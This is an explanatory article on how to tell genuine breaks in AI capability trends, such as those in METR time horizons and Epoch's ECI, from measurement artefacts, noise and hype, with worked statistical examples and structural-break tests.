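# Telling genuine discontinuities in AI capability from noise and hype

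## What a discontinuity is and what can be mistaken for one

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mainly by testing each new system and plotting its score against its release date. Over a few years the points often fall close to a line, which people extend to forecast what later systems will do. A discontinuity is a departure from an established trend that is too large to be ordinary variation. Claims of one get so much attention because forecasts and plans based on the old line go wrong after it. In November 2026, for example, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Judging a claim like that requires knowing what METR charted, on what scale, and how much the scores vary when nothing has changed.

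Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with scoring rules that researchers use to compare models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at the time of its release, and a frontier series records the best score any model has achieved up to each date. Many recent frontier models are reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the training process adjusts it toward the attempts that scored well. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article on the news site Transformer, reported striking results from this method on problems whose answers are easy to verify, as benchmark answers tend to be.

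### Jumps, breaks and curves

On an imaginary benchmark, the best model scores 100 points in year 0 and the record rises by 10 points a year. The table shows this steady series, the same series with random error in each score, and three ways progress could be faster.

| Year | Steady trend | Steady trend with noise | Level jump | Slope break | Smooth acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 102 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
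| 1 | 110 | 107 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 | 120 | 120 | 122 |
| 3 | 130 | 133 | 130 | 130 | 136 |
| 4 | 140 | 138 | 170 | 150 | 152 |
| 5 | 150 | 149 | 180 | 170 | 170 |
| 6 | 160 | 164 | 190 | 190 | 190 |
| 7 | 170 | 168 | 200 | 210 | 212 |

A trend is the regular path underlying the scores, here a gain of 10 points a year, and variation is the scatter around it. In the noisy column, the yearly gain ranges from 4 to 15 points even though the underlying rate stays constant. Someone who looked only at years 4 to 6 would see a gain of 13 points a year and might well report an acceleration.

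A level jump is a one-off step up, after which progress continues at the old rate. For example, the series gains 30 extra points in year 4 and then climbs by 10 a year again. A slope break is a lasting change in the rate. In the table, the rate doubles after year 3, so the slope ratio (the new rate divided by the old one) is 2. The two can happen together.

Health researchers have a standard way of writing this down, because they face the same problem when they ask whether a new law changed a disease rate. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, describe the method: fit the trend before the event, extend it past the event as the "counterfactual", and compare what happened with the extension. In the form that *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* uses, with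 simpler letters, the equation is

score at time t = a + b·t + J·D + c·(t − T)·D + error

where a is the starting level, b the old yearly rate and T the time of the break. D is 0 before the break and 1 from then on. J is then the size of the level jump and c the change in slope. The level-jump column has J = 30, c = 0 and T = 4. The slope-break column has J = 0, c = 10 and T = 3.

In smooth acceleration, each year's gain is 2 points larger than the last from year 1 on, so there is no time T at which the trend breaks. Progress can be extremely fast in this way without being discontinuous. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* makes this distinction using the example of world economic output, which over ten thousand years roughly follows a curve whose growth rate keeps rising.

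A break and a curve are clearly different in theory but often hard to tell apart in data. The last two columns of the table are never more than 6 points apart, and from year 4 they stay within 2, so scores with errors of a few points could hardly separate them. The research group Epoch AI had this problem with real scores when it fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability for *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). On three of the measures, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, but several smoothly accelerating curves also did well. It was much clearer that progress had sped up than whether it had done so suddenly or gradually.

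A level jump and a slope break can be just as hard to tell apart early on. Both columns reach 190 in year 6, so the first high score fits either one. Later scores distinguish them, because they keep pulling away from the old line only after a slope break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, applies this distinction to Anthropic's models. A chart of only the public models can be read as showing a single step at Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, and an unchanged rate otherwise. Mowshowitz argues that this reading no longer fits once the company's unreleased models are added.

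### Measuring a jump in years

A reader who doesn't know a test can't tell whether a 30-point jump on it is large. AI Impacts, a research project that looked for abrupt progress in the history of technology, therefore converted jumps into years of progress by dividing the size of each jump by the previous yearly rate. A 30-point jump on a trend of 10 points a year is three years of progress at once.

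AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the full procedure, which converts all the progress since the last data point into years at the previous rate, then subtracts the years that actually passed. In the table, the score rises by 40 points between years 3 and 4. That is four years of progress in one year, so the discontinuity is three years. AI Impacts gives the example of a quantity that had been growing by 2 units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years. Those 200 units are 100 years of progress, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. Because of the subtraction, a field that makes no progress for a century and then catches up all at once shows no discontinuity.

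The result is accurate only if the old rate is. AI Impacts computed that rate from the first and last points of a stretch of data that a researcher had chosen as the relevant trend. If noise had made the old rate in the table look like 8 points a year, the same 30 points would count as almost four years of progress. For this reason, the project called a case "robust" only if a researcher judged it a clear departure from an established trend, rather than a surprise in data too sparse or erratic to extrapolate.

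AI Impacts called a jump substantial if it was at least ten years ahead of the earlier trend, and large if it was at least a hundred. The steamship Great Eastern very likely met the ten-year threshold. Disputes about AI concern far smaller jumps. The essay *Over eight months of progress in two* looks at Anthropic's AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Read off the chart, the score rose from about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to about 161 for Mythos Preview two months later. At the earlier rate of nearly 16 points a year, a rise of 8 points would have taken about six months instead of two, so the discontinuity is about four months.

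The slope ratio is the more natural measure for a slope break, but it is sensitive to where the break is placed. Anthropic's figures in the same essay give a ratio of 1.86 if the break comes at Opus 4.5 and 4.28 if it comes one model later, at Opus 4.6. The larger ratio depends almost entirely on how far one model, Mythos Preview, was above the line.

### The choice of scale

This all assumes that a one-point gain represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the axis. Consider a quantity that doubles every year: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64. On a linear axis, the curve looks nearly flat at first and then rises steeply, and the latest gain is always bigger than all the earlier ones combined. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples, the same numbers form a straight line with no jump.

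The years-of-progress measure has the same problem. Up to the score of 32, the average gain is 31 points in five years, or 6.2 a year. If a researcher assumes a linear trend, the next gain, 32 points, counts as more than five years of progress in a single year, and each following year brings another such "jump". The same scores show no discontinuity at all if the researcher assumes an exponential trend. AI Impacts had to make this choice for each historical series, and leaned toward exponential in ambiguous cases.

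Among AI measures, the choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale matters most for METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. The time horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so a chart of the raw hours curves sharply upward even if the doubling time has been constant. Epoch AI takes the logarithm before fitting any curve, so "acceleration" in its analysis means growth faster than exponential.

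Benchmarks rank models fairly well, but there is no neutral scale for measuring ability. Nobody has shown, for example, that going from 20% to 30% takes the same improvement in ability as going from 80% to 90%. Smoothly stretching an axis can turn a gentle curve into a straight line or the reverse, so whether progress is smoothly accelerating depends on the scale. A sharp kink depends less on the scale, because stretching the axis multiplies the rates of improvement just before and just after the break by the same factor, leaving their ratio unchanged. But it takes precise and frequent scores to know that a kink is sharp, and the scale itself can cause a kink in the scores.

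### Noise, hype and four separate claims

Noise here means movement in the scores that does not come from a change in the underlying rate of progress. Some of it is measurement error. METR pays people to do its tasks to learn how long they take, and Fox points out in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the uncertainty around each time horizon has been growing, so the newest points, which get the most attention, are the least certain. Noise also comes from the timing of releases. A frontier series stays flat until somebody releases a better model, and Epoch AI notes that more frequent releases can by themselves look like faster progress.

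Hype is a claim that goes further than its evidence. The cause may be commercial interest, honest excitement or the shortness of a headline, and a hyped claim can still turn out to be true. Usually it starts with evidence for one proposition and ends with the assertion of another. Four propositions in particular get run together:

- The measured trend changed.
- The underlying ability changed.
- A particular cause changed it.
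- The change will last.

The worked example in the tutorial by Lopez Bernal and colleagues shows these differences. After Italy banned smoking in public places in January 2005, hospital admissions for acute coronary events were 11% lower than expected from the earlier level. The measured series changed, but hospitals had been introducing a new diagnostic test since 2000, and a new test can change the number of recorded cases without any change in actual heart disease. Even if heart disease did decline, a healthy-eating campaign at the same time could have been the cause. A real fall caused by the ban might also have faded later.

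Measures of AI progress can also rise more than the thing they are meant to track. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but added that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Useful output changed by some smaller factor that nobody measured.

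METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's rate of progress has about doubled. The evidence is strongest for the measured trend, weaker for underlying ability, and weakest for the cause. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures for the trend. METR put the slope ratio of the AECI, with the break in October 2025, at 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. On underlying ability, METR limited its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". It also got a ratio of only 1.4 when it included the models of all developers, and one of its two explanations was that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low. If so, some of the later rise is a correction. METR guessed that AI's own help in building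 new models accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and called that judgment substantially uncertain. Outsiders can do little to check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year before, which reports the central estimate fairly but omits its limits.

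Whether a change will last depends largely on what caused it. Soon after the release of Mythos Preview, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed four explanations for the model's high score. The score might be a fluke, or Anthropic catching up on a measure where it had lagged. Anthropic might have used an unusual amount of computing power for training, in which case the gain is real but the pace can't continue. The model might have picked up general skills for long tasks, which would carry over to its successors. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that each advance now speeds up the next. All four explanations fit the same score, but they imply very different rates of progress over the next year. Todd thought the fluke and the computing power were the most plausible explanations but said it was too early to tell.

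A temporary slope break looks like a level jump on a long enough chart, because the lead gained during the faster period remains after it ends. The essay *METR time horizons* describes a scenario in which time horizons double every three and a half months for two years, then go back to doubling every seven months. Horizons would double nearly seven times in those two years instead of about three and a half, so models would end up with horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have had, a lead of two years at the old pace.

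### Two ways to be wrong

Detecting breaks in a series requires a rule for when to declare one, and any rule will sometimes be wrong. A false alarm is a break declared where there was none. Power is the probability that a test detects a break of a given size when there is one. Detection delay is the time between a break and the point when there is enough evidence to declare it.

The table shows the trade-off between detecting a break quickly and avoiding false alarms. Suppose an analyst knows the old trend and declares a break as soon as a score is more than 15 points above it. The analyst detects the level jump immediately, in year 4. The slope break puts the score only 10 points above the trend in year 4 and 20 in year 5, so the analyst declares it two years after it began. Lowering the threshold to 3 points cuts that delay to one year, but it also causes a false alarm in year 6 of the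 noisy series, in which nothing changed.

More data eases the conflict. Lopez Bernal and colleagues note that a test has more power when there are more observations and when they are split evenly before and after the break, and that studies with few time points or small expected effects may have too little power. New AI measures usually have a short history, and there is always little data after the most recent break. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth of its measures, which is built from a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, but it had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. With so short a baseline, the test could easily have missed a break, so the result is weak evidence that none occurred.

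False alarms and missed discontinuities both do harm. After a false alarm, governments may impose unnecessary restrictions, firms may invest for a boom that doesn't come, and people may discount the next warning. A missed or late detection leaves stronger models under safeguards suited to weaker ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma", in which acting ahead of the evidence may prove useless or harmful, while waiting for it may leave society exposed. Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research provides an example. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by that date, almost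 four months before the review came out.

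## How capability scores can create or hide a break

Epoch AI and METR infer an AI model's ability from its test results, using a formula that relates its chance of success to the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty. For anyone looking for a break, an error that grows as models improve matters much more than one that inflates every score by the same amount. The growing error bends the trend line, which looks just like a change in the pace of progress, while the constant error raises the line without changing its slope.

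### How Epoch AI builds the ECI

The ECI uses item response theory (IRT), a statistical model from educational testing that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α·(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as the ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. The formula is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100% and passes through 50% where capability equals difficulty. The slope controls how steeply the curve climbs at that point. Epoch AI compares WeirdML with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, so the same progress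 looks more than twice as fast on ARC-AGI.

Most models have taken only some of the benchmarks, so Epoch AI links the benchmarks through the models they share. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 0.1, and an old model scores 50% on the easy one. A middling model scores 82% on the easy benchmark and 18% on the hard one, which puts its capability 15 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 15 points below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore 30 points more difficult, so a new model that scores 50% on it must be 30 points more capable than the old model, although the two never took the same test. In practice, Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the floor or the ceiling carry little information.

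The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty would change nothing. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and every other model's uncertainty is relative to those two. It puts GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, at 161.7 and Claude Fable 5, released seven weeks later, at 162.5. The frontier series therefore rises by 0.8 points, but the intervals are about six points wide, so it is hard to say which model is better.

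Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should be equally "impressive" anywhere on it. This depends on using a logistic curve. With a slope of 0.1, a rise from 50% to 73% is worth 10 points, and so is a rise from 73% to 88%. A different S-shaped curve would space the same models differently. Scores also shift slightly as Epoch AI adds data, even for models with no new results. To learn whether a break was visible last June, an analyst needs the scores as they stood then.

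### How METR builds the time horizon

METR's unit is easier to grasp because it is human working time. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 software tasks that take people from about a second to 30 hours. Sixty-six are tiny actions from SWAA, 157 come from a broader collection, HCAST, and five are open-ended research problems from RE-Bench. METR paid professionals to do the tasks, typically with about four attempts per task, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that 29% of the tasks had no usable timings, so METR used an expert's estimate for those. Each AI then attempts each task several times, usually eight, and passes or fails each attempt.

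The formula appears in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026):

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the AI's 50% time horizon, and β sets how fast the AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same form as the ECI's, with log h as ability and log t as difficulty. The main difference is that Epoch AI infers difficulty from the scores, whereas METR takes it from the human timings.

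When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is h multiplied by (1/4)^(1/β), which is a fifth of h if β is 0.86. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were about five times shorter than the 50% horizons and followed a similar trend. But the similarity between the trends is weaker evidence than it looks, because both horizons come from the same fitted curve, which has only two parameters.

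The shared curve can make a better performance look worse. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes fails tasks that take a person a few minutes, so the best-fitting curve is shallow and does not fall to 50% success until tasks reach 12 hours. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the curve became steeper and the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours.

Until March 2026, METR's fit also contained an error that can bend a trend. A penalty term made every curve slightly too shallow, which lowered the 50% horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones. Removing the term cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

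A broader objection is that METR's formula produces the exponential trend by itself. *How to game the METR plot* argues that, with a logistic curve, any new model that solves one more task will almost automatically continue the line. That seems too strong. A reply points out that many other curves give the same exponential trend. Nguyen and Fithian add that release dates play no part in the fit, so the steady rise over time is an empirical finding. Although the formula determines how much an extra solved task adds to a model's horizon, it can't determine when a model will solve that task.

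### All-or-nothing scoring

Many tests give credit only for complete success. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, all of which must go right. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.80 completes the task 11% of the time. At 0.95 the completion rate is 60%, and at 0.99 it is 90%. The table shows a model whose error rate per step halves every year.

| Year | Error rate per step | Ten-step task completed | Steps it can chain with a 50% chance of success |
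|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.6% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 20% | 11% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 10% | 35% | 6.6 |
| 3 | 5% | 60% | 13.5 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 78% | 27 |
| 5 | 1.25% | 88% | 55 |

The third column shows almost no ability, then a surge, then a slowdown, although the halving kept a steady pace. The last column, a time horizon counted in steps, roughly doubles every year. If real tasks were chains of equally hard steps, measuring horizons would undo the distortion. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes that it is an empirical question whether the early stages of short and long tasks are comparable at all.

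Researchers have debated this effect under the name "emergent abilities". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness mostly came from the scoring. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, scores rose smoothly with model size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

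Wei replied that for many tasks only an exact answer is useful, so the jump is real for the user even if the underlying ability improved smoothly. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, then found that on some benchmarks models stayed near chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. A sudden rise on an all-or-nothing test is therefore poor evidence of a sudden rise in ability, but some sudden rises remain when the scoring changes. The dispute was also about jumps between small and large models, which become jumps in time only if nobody releases the sizes in between.

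### Saturation and replacement

A test can completely hide progress when scores are already near its maximum. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, but scores then rose only to 88.7% in 2024 and 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder successor, scores started at 13.4% in early 2025, and the best model had reached 44.7% by April 2026. Someone who followed whichever test was popular at the time would have seen progress stall and then surge simply because the test changed.

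The ECI's linking of benchmarks largely solves this problem, but the links can be inaccurate. Suppose the true slope of a new, hard benchmark is 0.12 and the fit estimates it at 0.10. Every gain measured on that benchmark then comes out 20% too large. Once it becomes the main test that still separates the best models, the series' trend steepens by a factor of about 1.2, even though the rate of progress hasn't changed. An error that made gains look too small could hide a real break.

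When a model saturates METR's task suite, the interval around its estimated time horizon widens, because no tasks remain that the model reliably fails. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. A much stronger model might look about the same on this suite, with a somewhat higher estimate and an even less certain upper limit.

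METR has already had to renew the suite once. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the move to Time Horizon 1.1 added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. A similar trend in both versions would be reassuring about the revision, but it wouldn't be a replication, because the versions share 155 tasks.

### Too few long tasks

Evidence for a recent break comes from the newest models, whose horizons depend on a handful of tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more have measured human times. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

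More attempts at the same tasks don't help much, but new tasks are expensive. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent, an AI would pass all or fail all of its attempts at about 60% of tasks. The actual share is 83%, so the eighth attempt usually has the same result as the first. As for new tasks, METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000.

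Errors in the estimated human completion times also inflate the longest time horizons. METR estimates that 80% of expert guesses fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. The tasks with the longest estimates are disproportionately overestimated, so a model that solves them gets credit for hours that no human would have needed. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but it hardly changed models before Opus 4.5. If the correction is right, the errors added about two thirds of a doubling to the end of the series and very little to earlier points, which would create a false appearance of acceleration. METR stresses that the correction is uncertain and could not rule out a reduction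 anywhere from zero to 60%.

Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original paper, relays a related worry in a note for METR. Most of the longer tasks have no measured times, so a consistent error in estimating their lengths could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025. Such an error might exaggerate a break or make a real one look smaller than it was.

### Training toward the test

Developers can raise a score without raising the general ability it is meant to measure. The crudest way is to train on the test questions. METR checked for this by dropping the tasks it had made public, about 15% of the suite. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR also noted that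 the model is unusually good at optimization problems like those in RE-Bench. The drop is probably another case of a few tasks having a large effect.

Practice on similar problems is harder to rule out, and developers have good reason to do it. Kwa points out that any task a computer can grade can also be used to train models through reinforcement learning. To create gradable tasks that don't overstate the models' abilities, a test designer would have to make them more realistic than the companies' own. When a company starts training on a new kind of task, its models' scores on that kind may jump. The jump reflects real improvement on those tasks but can be little evidence of improvement on others. METR found that horizons on visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software.

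In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. When the models were asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A break found on tasks that a computer can check therefore may not extend to work that calls for judgment.

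### Larger budgets and more frequent releases

A reasoning model usually does better when it can think longer or make more attempts. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 at two computing budgets. It scored 75.7% at the lower budget and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. At the slope Epoch AI gives for ARC-AGI, that difference corresponds to nearly 4 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. On this one test, then, extra computing gave the same model a gain equivalent to much of a doubling.

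The extra ability that a bigger budget buys is real for anyone willing to pay for it. But if evaluators allow bigger budgets each year, the trend in scores reflects both better models and higher spending. A single increase in the budget looks like a level jump, and a budget that starts growing faster looks like a slope break, which will fade when spending reaches its limit. The time horizon doesn't correct for this, because it measures how long tasks take humans, not how much the AI's attempt cost.

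A numerical example illustrates Epoch AI's warning, mentioned earlier, about frequent releases. Suppose a company's best internal model gains a steady 10 points a year. If the company releases it once a year, the public record is on average half a year, or 5 points, behind. If the company switches to quarterly releases, the average lag falls to an eighth of a year, or 1.25 points. The public series gains an extra 3.75 points during the switch, then returns to its old rate. An analyst who fits a line through the months around the switch will find a pace faster than 10 points a year.

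Frequent releases can also raise the top score through measurement error alone. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of four equally good models will score about 2 points above their true level on average, and the best of ten about 3. A frontier series records only the best score, so it drifts upward as more models are released, even if the models are no better. Kwa advises against caring whether a model is just below the frontier or 20% above it.

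### Two reanalyses of the time horizon

Two reanalyses from late 2026 tested how far METR's trend depends on its assumptions. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, questioned the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Using METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs, they inferred each task's difficulty from which AIs passed it and fitted a flexible curve between difficulty and time. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is barely harder for an AI than a two-minute one. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though each is a tenfold increase.

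A good overall fit can hide a stretch like this. *BRIDGE* (2026) fitted a straight line to METR's tasks, and the line explained 81% of the variation. But Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted the results of held-out tasks better than the straight line on all twelve of their measures, and it moved the horizons of some GPT-4-era models outside METR's original 95% intervals.

The flat stretch apparently did not put a false jump into METR's chart as models crossed it. After rescaling, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of the AIs' underlying abilities almost exactly matched METR's published horizons, with an R² of 0.996. Their own corrected horizons matched METR's less closely. Because METR assumed that difficulty rises in a straight line, its chart seems to track ability well but to give somewhat unreliable values in minutes. The corrected horizons would jump as a steadily improving model crossed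 the flat stretch. The match between ability and METR's horizons might not last, since nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on November 29, examines the estimates of how long each task takes people. METR treats these lengths as exactly known. ErnestScribbler carried their uncertainty through the whole calculation, including the attempts in which people failed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting the failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual workers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

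These results are consistent because a doubling time depends only on the ratios between horizons. Even if the correction were 28% for the weakest model and 47% for the strongest, it would add only a fifth of a doubling to a series that has doubled more than a dozen times since GPT-2. The analysis could not test whether METR tended to have stronger people time the harder tasks, a bias that would grow along the scale. If it did, those tasks take an ordinary professional longer than their ratings suggest, and the true horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

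A robust estimate of the long-run doubling time doesn't make evidence of a recent break robust, because the long-run rate draws on the whole series while the break depends on the last few points, where the tasks are scarcest. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four differently shaped trends to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. The trends fit the past about equally well but disagreed strongly about the future.

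### Whether the two series confirm each other

The ECI and the time horizon both appeared to speed up in 2024. One can argue that the same artefact may have produced both results, in which case they are not independent findings.

Reasoning models arrived in 2024, along with a wave of new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, where reasoning models do best. The newer benchmarks also tend to have steeper slopes. Epoch AI's formula for the ECI allows for differences in slope, but only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. If they don't, or if the mix of tests tilts toward what the newest models are good at, the ECI can show a kink even when progress is steady.

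METR's suite has a similar seam where the tiny SWAA tasks end and the longer HCAST tasks begin. All-or-nothing scoring makes long tasks more sensitive to small improvements. In the table above, halving the error rate from 10% to 5% raises success on a one-step task by 5 percentage points and on a ten-step task by 25. METR's formula has no separate slope for each task, so it can't account for this difference. As the best models moved from SWAA to HCAST, their scores could have started rising faster even if the pace of improvement hadn't changed. The kink would then fall at about the same time as the ECI's, because reasoning models and longer tasks arrived together.

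Training could also link the two series. A critic replying to comments at Transformer argues that agreement among benchmarks proves little when the leading companies tune their models for all of them.

The argument shows that the two series aren't independent, but not that the acceleration was false. If human time is proportional to the number of steps, the horizon in the table doubles steadily whatever happens to the raw scores, so the boundary between the two kinds of task matters only to the extent that METR's curve fits them badly. METR found that dropping the SWAA tasks changed its horizons by less than 10%, which counts against a large effect for later models. That finding can't settle what happened to the early models, because few tasks other than SWAA can measure them.

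WeirdML is a useful comparison because it is a single test, so joining benchmarks or changing their mix can't affect its trend. A shallow slope can't explain its lack of acceleration, since the same slope applies before and after the break. The lack of acceleration suggests that the break is an artefact, but WeirdML's short baseline makes this weak evidence. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis doesn't support either side, because it also assumes that all tasks separate models equally sharply. Fitting a separate slope for each task would test the argument directly, but METR listed this among the changes it could not make for its March analysis.

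## Testing a finished series for a break

Even if every score were accurate, an analyst would still have to decide whether one straight line or two describes them better. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because both can be set to match the single line, and they usually fit better because they can also fit some of the noise. A break test measures how much the second line improves the fit and compares that with the improvement expected from noise alone. These tests apply to a finished series. Monitoring a series as new scores arrive is a different problem with its own error rates.

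### A date fixed in advance

The oldest of the standard tests comes from the economist Gregory Chow. Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, considered an analyst who has fitted a line and wants to know whether further observations belong to it. The analyst fits one line to the whole series, then separate lines to the points before and after the suspected date, and calculates

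F = [(S − S1 − S2)/k] / [(S1 + S2)/(n − 2k)]

A residual is the vertical distance between a point and the line. S is the sum of the squared residuals around the single line, and S1 and S2 are the same sums around the two separate lines. n is the number of points, and k is the number of coefficients in each line, which is 2 for a line with its own level and slope. The numerator is the reduction in squared error per extra coefficient, and the denominator estimates the ordinary noise. Without a break the two should be about equal, so F should be near 1.

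For example, if 20 scores give an S of 80 and an S1 + S2 of 50, the numerator is 30/2 = 15, the denominator is 50/16 = 3.125, and F is 4.8. If the errors are independent, normally distributed and equally large throughout, noise alone pushes F above 3.63 in 5% of series and to 4.8 or higher in about 2.3%, so the analyst can reject the single line at the usual 5% level.

Sometimes only one or two models have appeared since the suspected date, too few to fit a second line. Chow's paper also covers this case. With only one new model, the test amounts to checking whether that observation falls inside the range the old line predicts.

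In either form, the analyst must choose the date without looking at the data. Hansen (1992) gives the example of the 1974 oil shock. Economists "know" that it slowed output in many countries because they saw output slow afterwards, so an ordinary Chow test at 1974 is no longer fair. The same problem affects September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model. It looks like the natural break date for AI partly because scores rose faster after it.

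### The penalty for searching

An analyst with no date in mind can calculate F at every possible date and keep the largest value. Richard Quandt proposed this in 1960, but according to Hansen few people used it, because nobody knew how large the biggest F would be in a series without a break. The ordinary threshold is too low, since testing more dates makes it more likely that noise alone will produce a large F. Multiplying the p-value by the number of dates would usually overcorrect, because neighbouring dates split the data in almost the same way.

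Donald Andrews published the missing theory in 1993. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives thresholds recalculated from 100,000 simulations. They refer to k times F, so for a line with two coefficients they have to be halved:

| Dates the analyst searches | 5% threshold for F in a long series |
|---|---|
| One date, fixed in advance | 3.0 |
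| The middle 20% of the series | 4.6 |
| The middle 70% | 5.9 |
| The middle 90% | 6.4 |

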